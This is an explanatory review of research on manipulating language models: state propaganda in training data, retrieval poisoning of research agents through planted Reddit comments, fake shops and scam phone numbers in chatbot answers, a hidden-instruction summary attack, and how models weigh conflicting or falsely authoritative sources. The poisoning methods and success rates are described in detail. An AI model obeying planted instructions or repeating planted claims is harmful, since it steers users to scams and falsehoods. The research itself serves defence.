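In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined evidence from training data, an experiment and commercial chatbots. They chose China because its government sends newspapers scripts to print, which makes the text traceable. They collected 530,694 scripted articles and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

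The team looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training set derived from Common Crawl. They counted the five-word sequences in each document and calculated how far two documents overlapped:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

a and b are the lists of counts for the two documents. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if they use the same sequences equally often. If each document contains 100 different sequences and they share 20, the similarity is 20 / (10 × 10) = 0.2, the lowest score the team counted as a match.

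About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number of pages from the Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread to other parts of the web.

The training data of commercial models is secret, so Waight and colleagues tested five of them for memorised phrases. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state's text, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models were probably trained on the phrases, but the test doesn't show that this affected the opinions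 in their answers.

To test that, the team trained versions of Llama 2 13B further on Chinese text and then gave them ordinary instruction training in English. The Chinese text was scripted news for one version, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics for another, and other web pages from CulturaX for a third. The team used a language model to judge whether each version's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. If the extra training had no effect, a version's answers would be judged more favourable about half the time.

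After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time. The other texts had a smaller effect. When the team asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages said it is, while the model trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The effect also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

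This is the causal evidence, because the versions differed only in their extra training text. But Llama 2 had previously been trained on very little Chinese, and the new articles came at the end of its training, when they probably had more influence. A commercial model is trained on far more Chinese text in a mixed order, so scripted news may change it less.

The team then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine human judges couldn't tell which language a question had been in. For questions about China, the judges found GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for other questions. When a language model judged the answers, the pattern also appeared in GPT-4o and two Claude models, and in answers to questions that real users had written about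 Xi or the Communist Party.

These comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they don't show why. People writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China, and in the Llama experiment even web pages that didn't match the state's text had some effect. Censorship could also contribute by removing critical pages, which would be a form of state influence other than scripted news.

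The broadest comparison covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. The pattern did not appear for questions about the United States or China in the same languages, so these languages do not simply make every answer more positive. The evidence is correlational, and countries with less press freedom also differ in other ways, such as how much independent writing they have online.

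Most of the original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues later repeated the tests of memorised phrases and the comparisons between languages and countries with models current in 2026. The newer models completed more of the state's phrases, and all of them still described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

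A model's national origin can be a poor guide to its answers. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models adapted from the same base model for different language communities, asking them about Russian claims such as the denial of the killings at Bucha. When questioned in Russian, the model made for Ukrainian speakers resisted these claims least, and the one made for Russian speakers rejected them most strongly. The choice of training text and the form of the question mattered more than the model's intended community.

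### Blocklists and their limits

Developers can leave known propaganda sites out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. They knew of no earlier model built this way. They justified the filter partly by citing NewsGuard's figure of one in three. That audit tested chatbots with web search, so it is weak evidence about training data.

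A blocklist takes little work to apply and is easy to check, and it can also be used when a chatbot reads web pages to answer a question. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of hostile state sites for chatbots to exclude from their searches. The list has to keep growing because the network adds new domains. Blocking the network's copies also leaves the original articles available on other sites.

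Propaganda is harder to block once it has spread to other sites. Blocking known government and news sites would have missed 88% of the documents that matched the Chinese state's text. A filter that compared wording instead of web addresses would catch more of these copies. But it would also remove articles that quote the propaganda to refute it, and it could only find text that resembles propaganda someone has already collected. One such collection is *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of search results in several languages that people labelled for Russian propaganda.

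Adding reliable text to training data may help where removing bad text does not. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others found that models may handle false stories much better once their training data includes fact-checks of those stories. A new fact-check can reach a chatbot through search almost at once, but it enters the training data only when the developer trains a new model.

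## Planting text for systems that search the web while answering

Chatbots that search the web can pick up a new falsehood almost at once, just as they can a new fact-check. Text planted for training has to get through a crawl, several filters and post-training, and the attacker then has to wait months for the developer to release a model. Text planted for search only has to be on a page that the search engine indexes and ranks highly. One page may be enough, because the software puts it in the model's context beside the question. The same page can affect several chatbots if they use the same search engine. The effect is less lasting, since it ends when somebody removes the text and the search engine updates its copy.

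### Closed collections

Early research on this route, known as retrieval poisoning, used closed collections of documents. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added false texts to collections of millions of documents. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for answering from retrieved text.) When they added five texts written for a particular question, the system gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. Each text had to resemble the question closely enough for the search to select it, and then lead the model to the false answer.

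The experiment assumed that the attacker could write to the collection. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, point out that this is often unrealistic, since a stranger can't normally add files to a company's private documents. Anyone can publish a web page, but getting a search engine to return it is difficult. Businesses spend more than $80 billion a year trying to rank higher in ordinary search results. A comment on a popular forum thread avoids both problems, because strangers can post there and the thread already ranks highly.

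### Different questions, same pages

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov at Cornell Tech studied research agents, which turn one question into several searches whose wording an attacker can't predict. They measured how often the same pages came up for different questions, to judge whether one comment could mislead an agent that reads many pages.

The researchers used 176 questions in 11 topic groups. Each group contained different wordings of one or more basic requests, such as how to cancel Xfinity internet or where to find the best Mexican food near Austin. They chose topics where people often want advice from other users and where manipulation could be profitable, so the questions don't represent web searches in general. Three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered the questions using Google's search results. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the reports.

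The team calculated the recurrence of each page within a group:

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieved the page / questions in the group

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, so the video's recurrence was 11/11, or 1. In at least 10 of the 11 groups of questions, each agent retrieved some user-generated page for two or more questions. STORM retrieved 48 such pages on cancelling Xfinity or reaching its customer service, but only one on weight-loss supplements, where other kinds of site seem to dominate the results. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so a single comment on one of them could affect both agents.

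### Thirteen words

The team's software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting something fictional to the page that had come up most often for each agent and topic. The team did not post anything online. The agents usually received only a snippet of about 25 words from each page, partly because Reddit blocks simple programs from downloading its threads.

One addition recommended Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant near Austin that the team had invented. Co-STORM's report then called it "highly recommended for those looking for authentic Mexican cuisine" and cited the Reddit thread. The report also recommended real restaurants, so nothing in it would have looked odd to a reader.

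Zhang and colleagues separate two steps. The search first has to return the altered page, which they call exposure, and the agent then has to name the product in its report. No report named a product without exposure, so:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure]

The last term is the probability of a mention in runs where exposure occurred. If the search returns the altered page for 60 of 100 questions, and the agent names the restaurant in 30 of the 60 resulting reports, the result is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, or 30% of all reports.

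| Text altered | Agent | Altered text returned | Product named, when returned | Product named, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet of one page | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Snippets of three pages | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
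| Three full Reddit threads | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text. In the detailed results, those figures are the share of reports that named the product, counting only runs in which the search returned the altered page. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the product.

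OmniThink resisted the planted text best because it compares passages with each section of its report and keeps only the three closest matches. Co-STORM put every altered snippet into its notes. When the search returned the planted text, STORM always named a fictional roadside assistance company but never a fictional cryptocurrency. The team suspects that the model is less likely to accept claims about unknown cryptocurrencies.

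Very short additions worked less well. On questions about Xfinity, most reports cited the altered page when eight words were added, but the agents named the fictional service in only 15% to 43% of the reports with exposure. With about 21 words, the rate was 50% for OmniThink, 89% for STORM and 100% for Co-STORM.

The snippet tests assume that the planted sentence appears in the snippet. But a search engine chooses only a few words from a page that may contain hundreds of comments, and it could easily choose other words. A real attack could therefore also fail at this step, which the formula leaves out.

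### Full threads and fake supplements

The tests with full Reddit threads avoid this assumption. The team added about 130 words to the end of each thread, which typically had about 1,000 words, and let each agent select passages as usual. The planted text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of the text the agents retrieved. The abstract reports 30% to 53% for this test, but that range again counts only runs with exposure. Across all runs, the range was 18% to 31%.

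Zhang and colleagues find little difference for Co-STORM between these results and those from the tests that altered one snippet. The tests that altered three snippets are a closer match, because the team also altered three threads. Mentions after exposure were 9 to 12 percentage points lower with threads than with three snippets, even though the planted text was ten times as long. The rest of a long thread seems to dilute a planted comment, but only modestly.

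After the team released an early draft, they learned that moderators of forums about medical supplements were already dealing with this kind of spam. They then collected 460 questions from such forums, mostly about substances that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved. They wrote the planted text as if it came from a user who had found the original substance disappointing and switched to a nonexistent one. They tested only Co-STORM, which again received snippets.

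The search returned the planted text for 99 questions, and the agent named the fictional substance in 46 of those reports (46%), or 10% of all reports. The overall rate is lower mainly because the questions were more varied, so one thread fitted fewer of them and the search returned the planted text less often. A rate of 10% is still worrying when the advice concerns something people swallow or inject.

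### Commercial agents

The team could not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents because the companies' servers carry out the searches, so outsiders can't alter the results in transit. The only alternative was to post false text on real sites, which the team considered unethical, so they could only count the sources cited in the agents' finished reports.

Google's Gemini Deep Research cited 102 user-generated pages for more than one question in the same group. It cited one of them, a video about cancelling Xfinity, 19 times. This suggests that an attacker could predict some of its sources, but not how often Gemini would repeat a planted claim. OpenAI's agent cited only three user-generated pages in 176 reports, though it may have read others without citing them.

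The team also did not measure how long a planted comment would stay up before a moderator deleted it, or whether the same pages keep ranking highly from month to month. Newer models might be harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

### Three defences

The simplest defence is to drop user-generated content from the search results. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and reran Co-STORM on all 176 questions. The agent did not search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. A language model graded the reports 4.26 out of 5 on average, down from 4.30.

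According to the abstract, blocking these sites degrades the reports, but the measured loss is tiny. The team argues that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and may not capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but nobody asked readers which reports they found more useful. Blocking also fails if the attacker uses a site that isn't on the blocklist.

Screening each retrieved text is more selective. One common method discards text with high perplexity, because some older attacks produced garbled strings. Here the planted sentences were more fluent than the genuine posts, so such a filter would tend to discard real users' comments and keep the planted ones. A filter that flagged unusually fluent text would also do poorly. Given one planted and one genuine snippet, the three scores the team tried identified the planted one only 62% to 68% of the time, compared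 with 50% for guessing.

A language model could judge each snippet instead. Checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the agent's language model calls, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. The team calculated these increases but did not test how many planted sentences the model would catch. The model would also wrongly reject some snippets from users who simply like a product. As Zhang says in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a moderator can't ban people from recommending a good restaurant.

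The last defence is to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. The team compared each manipulated report with a clean one on the same question, and found them more alike than two clean reports on different questions from the same group. A filter that looks for unusual reports would therefore miss the manipulation. But this comparison favours the attacker, since reports on the same question should be similar and the planted text changed only a sentence or two. The team did not test a program that checks whether each recommended business exists, which might catch Sol Azteca but not a real restaurant that had praised itself on Reddit.

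### Marketers

Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means writing online content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, summarise or cite it. It succeeds search engine optimisation, which aims for a high place in a list of links. Research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that authoritative wording, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in an AI answer. Much GEO is harmless. For example, a hotel that states clearly on its website whether it accepts dogs helps both readers and chatbots.

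Planting text for AI search becomes manipulation when the writer hides who they are. 404 Media reports that the company RedRover advertises placing brands on Reddit to change AI search results. The forum r/biohackers banned discussion of peptides, which some people inject hoping to improve their health, because sellers were posting so much disguised advertising. Its moderator also described a thread in which a seemingly ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app. After the post drew replies, the user added a link to the app. The moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used automated accounts for some of the comments.

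These cases show that marketers are trying to influence AI answers, but not how often it works. Agencies publish success stories, but those are also advertising.

### Fake shops

A planted shop can do more harm than a planted restaurant tip because it can take people's money. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) describes a test by Podqi, a company that sells protection against counterfeits. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds in September 2026. About 9% contained a risky site, which Podqi defined as one that impersonated a brand, appeared to sell counterfeits or had an abandoned address. Podqi included abandoned addresses because a scammer could later buy them.

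Perplexity included a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Since 9% of all answers included a risky site, about 5% of all answers recommended one.

Chatbots gave risky sites 16% of the time when asked about regional shops and international delivery. Antipov describes an answer in which Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of Stüssy, a clothing brand, and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Chatbots also made up regional shops for brands that had none, so not every bad address came from planted text. Podqi counted the sites that chatbots showed but did not establish how each one got into the answers. It used prepared questions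 and did not measure how many people lost money. The overall rate of risky sites fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, but two rounds in one month are too few to show that the chatbots improved.

When a retailer's official website disappears, scammers can fill the resulting data void with fake shops. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next absorbed it. Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, told the Guardian that the retailer no longer had an official site, though customers probably still searched for one, Futurism reports. When someone asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley bags, it recommended cloned shops. According to TechSpot, these shops accept orders, deliver nothing and steal buyers' payment details.

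### Fake support numbers

Other scammers plant false customer service numbers. *Dark Sourcery*, a September 2026 report by the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, describes automated campaigns that post them online. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may get one of these numbers and reach a professional-sounding call centre. The staff offer to help but charge far more than the airline would, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026).

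The researchers' detection system found active campaigns against 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Citi. Scammers targeted all of these brands, but chatbots did not necessarily give a false phone number for each one. Thousands of new posts appeared each day, including on government and university websites, and archived copies remained available after the sites removed them. A blocklist of forums would miss those pages, and a rule that favours official-looking addresses could make the problem worse.

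Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes a similar scheme with fake support numbers for payment services Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. The scammers placed PDF files on hacked parts of government and educational websites. In some cases, a search engine's AI feature then listed a scam number as the one to call to report fraud, so people who had just been scammed could end up calling another scammer. Gizmodo reports that the security company Aurascape also found planted numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. None of these reports measures how often ordinary questions lead to a false number.

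### Pranks

Some people plant text to embarrass AI companies. In 2026 members of a Reddit forum posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. They added that the vice-president had infected him with a bite and had died at the age of 205. When people then asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead, its AI summary answered that he had "died, June 7, 2026, from rabies", according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). As with the glue on pizza, the summary left out the details that showed the posts were a joke. The false answer lasted "for some time" before it disappeared.

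AdNews calls the forum r/poison and says it gained 46,000 followers within months of its creation in January 2026. Its members talk of poisoning language models, but this success came through search. The summary repeated a claim about an event dated June 2026 soon enough for people to notice and for DuckDuckGo to correct it. That would be very fast for a newly trained model.

One person can do the same. Landymore describes how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot dog eating champion, a claim he had made up to show it could be done. The subject was probably a data void, as bixonimania had been, but the rabies story shows that false claims about famous people can also end up in answers.

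Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that these groups' methods work much like commercial optimisation: "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign".

### Planted claims and planted instructions

All these cases involve planted claims, such as "Sol Azteca has the best tacos", which the model treats as information about the world. An attack that hides an instruction in a page, such as "Add this link to your summary", is a prompt injection. In an early example, ChatGPT told a joke after reading instructions in a YouTube transcript.

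eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* describes a more harmful one. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, and when someone asks ChatGPT to summarise the page, the summary can include a fake warning or a link to a site that steals passwords. The attack works because language models struggle to tell their user's instructions from text in the material they read.

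A developer can train a model never to follow instructions in web pages and lose little, because the model rarely needs to follow them. But searching would be pointless if the model ignored every claim on the pages it retrieved, so it has to separate reliable claims from unreliable ones. A planted claim also doesn't need to be hidden. The person who asked for a restaurant could read it on Reddit and be fooled too.

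### Who should fix it

Reddit told 404 Media that it had been detecting manipulated content for 20 years and would ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. It also said that attempts to influence chatbots can backfire when users notice them. It later told AdNews that recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments and reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. But it took no action against the forum behind the rabies story, which it called r/poisonai, because the content was "clearly satire". Exempting satire is reasonable for human readers, but a search system can still retrieve it and present it as news.

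Antipov reports that after the Podqi test, Google and OpenAI said they were still improving the accuracy of their answers and their protection against fraudulent sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and said no system is perfectly accurate. According to Talk Android's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results*, some of the fake shops reportedly disappeared from ChatGPT's results after OpenAI learned of them. Removing shops one by one helps later customers, but scammers can quickly open new ones.

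The companies were less receptive to the report on telephone numbers. According to Globes, Google replied that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for the programme that rewards people who report security flaws. OpenAI closed the case as "not reproducible", because its model's answers vary from one request to the next. That variation is a reason to ask the same question many times and report how often the false number appears, since a false number in one answer out of 50 would still reach many people. Most of the affected businesses that replied said the problem was not theirs to solve, because nobody had broken into their systems.

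Triedman told 404 Media that language models in effect rely on Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors, most of whom are volunteers, to decide what is trustworthy. Requiring biometric checks before anyone can comment might help them, but Triedman did not recommend it and warned that stricter measures of this kind are more disruptive. Zhang thinks the problem belongs mainly to the AI companies. A German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show, which gives Google a financial reason to accept that view.

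## How models weigh sources that disagree

A model's search can return a planted claim beside pages that contradict it. If a forum commenter says hail falls only in winter and a weather service says it comes from thunderstorms, the model has to follow one of them, report both, or rely on what it learned in training. A careful reader would ask who wrote each page, how the writer could know, and whether one page copied the other. Models take some of this into account, but they also respond to wording and repetition, which are much easier to fake.

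### Relevance before reliability

In an early study, signs of reliability had little effect on which source a model agreed with. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages arguing each side. They gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which passage its answer agreed with. Adding scientific references to a passage or making its tone more neutral did not make the model more likely to agree with it, but adding a line that said the text was about the question made agreement considerably more likely.

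The models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. The team also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models had little information for judging the sources. The study therefore tested the effect of persuasive wording rather than trust in named sources.

### Naming the source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of names directly. They gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, so no model could have learned the right answer in training. Both versions of each fact were equally plausible. The sources, also invented, were government agencies, newspapers, people with ordinary names, and social media accounts such as "@GrantedMortal7505".

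The team asked each question with and without named sources, and measured the change:

source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

Suppose one table lists an invented woman as a dentist and another lists her as an architect. When the prompt doesn't name the sources, a model gives "dentist" a probability of 55%. When the prompt attributes the dentist table to a newspaper and the other to a social media account, the probability rises to 70%. The preference for the newspaper is the difference, 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any tendency to choose "dentist" for other reasons. The team also presented every pair in both orders, since position alone can affect the choice.

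All the models favoured a named source over an unnamed one. Overall, they ranked government first and newspapers second, followed by individuals and social media accounts, which were about level. Of the 13 models, 11 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, although anyone can buy followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

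The ranking may partly reflect expertise. The team matched each government agency to the subject, so a person's date of birth might come from a civil registry, which is likely to have an accurate record of it. The same models might give less weight to a government's account of its own conduct.

Nothing in the tables showed which version was true, so a careful reader would not have chosen either. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", but eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10% when the prompt named no sources. The team also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer clearly contradicted the model's choices between conflicting facts, so a model's answers about credibility do not reliably predict its choices.

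### Repeating the weaker source

Researchers set one government table against a social media claim presented in three ways, and measured how much each presentation changed which source the models preferred. The models' preference for the government source disappeared when the prompt repeated the social media claim.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points |
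| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points |
| One table naming two accounts | 6.2 points |

When the social media claim appeared in two tables, all the models switched to it, even when both tables came from the same account. When one table named two accounts, they still favoured the government. The models responded to how many times the claim was printed rather than how many people made it, although only a second person's agreement adds any evidence. This weakness would help anyone who posts a comment two hundred times or, like the Pravda network, copies a story across many sites.

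The effect of repetition depends on the model and the setting. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, looked for the illusory truth effect, the human tendency to rate a claim as truer after meeting it before. They showed four small models five simulated social media feeds that all contained the same statement, then asked the models to rate it from 1 to 7. Repetition raised the truth rating by 1.01 points in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.98 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.10 in Llama 3.1 8B, and had no significant effect in GPT-5-nano. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, so the statement may simply have become more familiar.

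Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both studies. Repetition barely changed its ratings of a single statement, but it reversed the model's choice between conflicting tables. So GPT-5-nano's resistance to repetition in the rating test doesn't show that it would resist repetition when sources disagree.

Telling a model to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they also penalised changes to its answers when nothing was repeated:

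training error = 0.2 × change without repetition + 0.8 × change with repetition

Both changes are measured from the original model's answers without repetition. The team combined this training with a prompt to consider credibility. When a government source competed with an unnamed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The preference for government also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The training examples used only newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of source.

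The repeated tables were identical, and the team acknowledges that deleting duplicates would have worked as well in this simple setting. Propagandists and marketers can reword their copies, and the experiment does not show whether the trained model would treat the reworded versions as repetition.

### Claims of authority

Preferring reliable sources also makes models vulnerable to anyone who can imitate one. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions. The note read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer, and did not identify the source. In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, it overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had got right without it.

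Hesitant wording overturned fewer answers in the five open models. Most of the eight models were also less likely to accept the same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert. Developers train models not to agree with everything a user says, and this result suggests that such training protects them less well against a confident document.

Deferring to experts is often sensible, but a model has to notice when they are wrong. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions. Endorsements of wrong answers misled the models more when the endorser was described as more expert, and made the models more confident in those answers. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) likewise found that answers attributed to human experts influenced models more than the same answers attributed to friends or other models, whether the answers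 were right or wrong.

Anyone can write "verified" on a web page, so a reading system could take its source label from the page's address, which is harder to fake. However, scammers have also placed text on hacked government sites. Another option is to alter the model. In three open models, Kumar and Chopra identified a pattern in the internal calculations that accompanied an endorsement by a source. Removing it cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points. They did not test whether the altered models still accepted correct information from a source, which a search system needs them to do.

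### Impossible statistics

A source can also gain authority by sounding scientific. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models workplace chats in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked the models for a best estimate. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know a company's customer retention rate. A senior partner, a bank and one of the company's customers give figures averaging about 82%, while an analyst gives 49%.

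The analyst's message came in several versions. Some gave only the figure, while others described a suitable method based on 2,400 accounts. Some of these added a 95% confidence interval, a range that indicates how precise an estimate is. For a sample of this size, a standard formula gives the distance from the estimate to either end of the range:

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400) ≈ 0.02

The range should therefore run from about 47% to 51%. In the impossible version it ran from 48.97% to 49.03%, more than 60 times too narrow.

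To measure how far the model followed the analyst, the researchers used an index:

influence = (estimate − consensus) / (source's value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other three sources. An index of 0 means that the model followed them, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure. With a consensus of 82, an analyst's figure of 49 and an estimate of 54, the result is:

(54 − 82) / (49 − 82) = (−28) / (−33) ≈ 0.85

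A plain average of all four sources would be 73.75, with an index of 0.25. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the narrow interval was suspicious, then gave the analyst's work "significant weight" and settled on 52% to 55%, a range that includes the estimate of 54.

Across three scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a sound method raised the source's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones. A source with a sound method deserves extra weight, but impossible numbers should reduce that weight. Technical jargon that did not suit the task had almost no effect, so not all scientific-sounding language swayed the models. Disclosing conflicts of interest also had little effect, changing the index by only about 0.02, while a sound method with valid statistics raised it by 0.445 when the source stood alone.

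When Pradhan and Goley showed models the analyst's claim alone and asked them to look for statistical problems, every model identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of trials. They conclude that models can detect such errors but do not use this ability when combining sources. In a marketing scenario, however, the models identified the error in at most 23% of trials, so much of the weight they gave that claim may come from failing to recognise the error.

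The detailed results for the customer scenario are also not as bad as the overall figure. With a sound method and no statistics, the analyst accounted for 60% of the four sources' combined influence on Claude Opus 4.5. Valid statistics raised this to 72%, while impossible ones left it at 60%. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed nearly the same pattern. These models gave the analyst little or no extra weight for impossible statistics, but they did not penalize the analyst for them either.

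### Prompts to check the numbers

The researchers then tried adding three different instructions. A general request to evaluate all sources critically had little effect. They also tried asking the model to check that each source's statistics were consistent, and giving it a checklist of the kinds of error in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. In each cell below, the first number is the source's influence with impossible statistics and the second is its influence with valid ones.

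| Model | No extra prompt | Verify the statistics | Checklist of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |

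A useful prompt would lower the first number without changing the second. Opus 4.5 was the clear exception, but asking the other models to verify the statistics mostly lowered both numbers by similar amounts, which made the models more distrustful in general rather than more discerning.

Pradhan and Goley reach the same verdict on the checklist, although it helped somewhat, widening the gap between the weight given to valid and impossible statistics in all six models. It also had serious side effects, as Sonnet 4.5 gave much less weight to valid statistics, while OLMo and Qwen gave more weight to impossible ones. A developer also could not normally write such a list, because it requires knowing the errors in advance.

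The models distrust sources in general partly because a model asked to look for faults tends to find them everywhere. When the six models reviewed single claims, they criticised every valid one too. Prompting a model to be suspicious therefore lowers its trust in good sources as well as bad ones.

The models may also lack a clear internal signal to act on. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal calculations of Qwen and OLMo. When a claim stood alone, the classifiers could usually tell impossible statistics from valid ones. In the four-source chat they did little better than chance at this, though they could still tell a suitable method from jargon. The information may survive in a form that these classifiers miss. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training is the cause, since published statistics are nearly always consistent and a model seldom has to check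 them to predict the next word.

### What the right weighting would be

Ideally, a source would count according to how often it is right about the subject, and copies would not count as extra sources. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first. An agency that is right 90% of the time supports its answer with odds of 9 to 1. Three forum users, each right 70% of the time, give the other answer. If they reached it independently, their combined odds are:

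(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1

A model should then slightly favor the forum users. But if two of them copied the third, their odds of being right are only 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, and the model should strongly favor the agency. Always believing the institution and counting pages can both give the wrong answer. In practice, nobody knows these percentages for most web pages, and it is often hard to tell who copied whom.

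A rough way to weigh sources is to give each type a fixed reliability score. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies this score by each document's similarity to the question. For example, a forum page with a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 would score 0.45, while a weather service's page with a similarity of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.9 would score 0.63 and rank higher. This method is easy to inspect and does not require changing the language model.

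The main objection to ranking sources by institution is that it favours official accounts even when they are wrong. A system that put governments first would have repeated the false Soviet account of the Katyn massacre. Schuster and colleagues, who describe models' preferences without recommending them, warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people can sometimes be more credible than the official view. Journals can fail too, and one cited the invented disease bixonimania.

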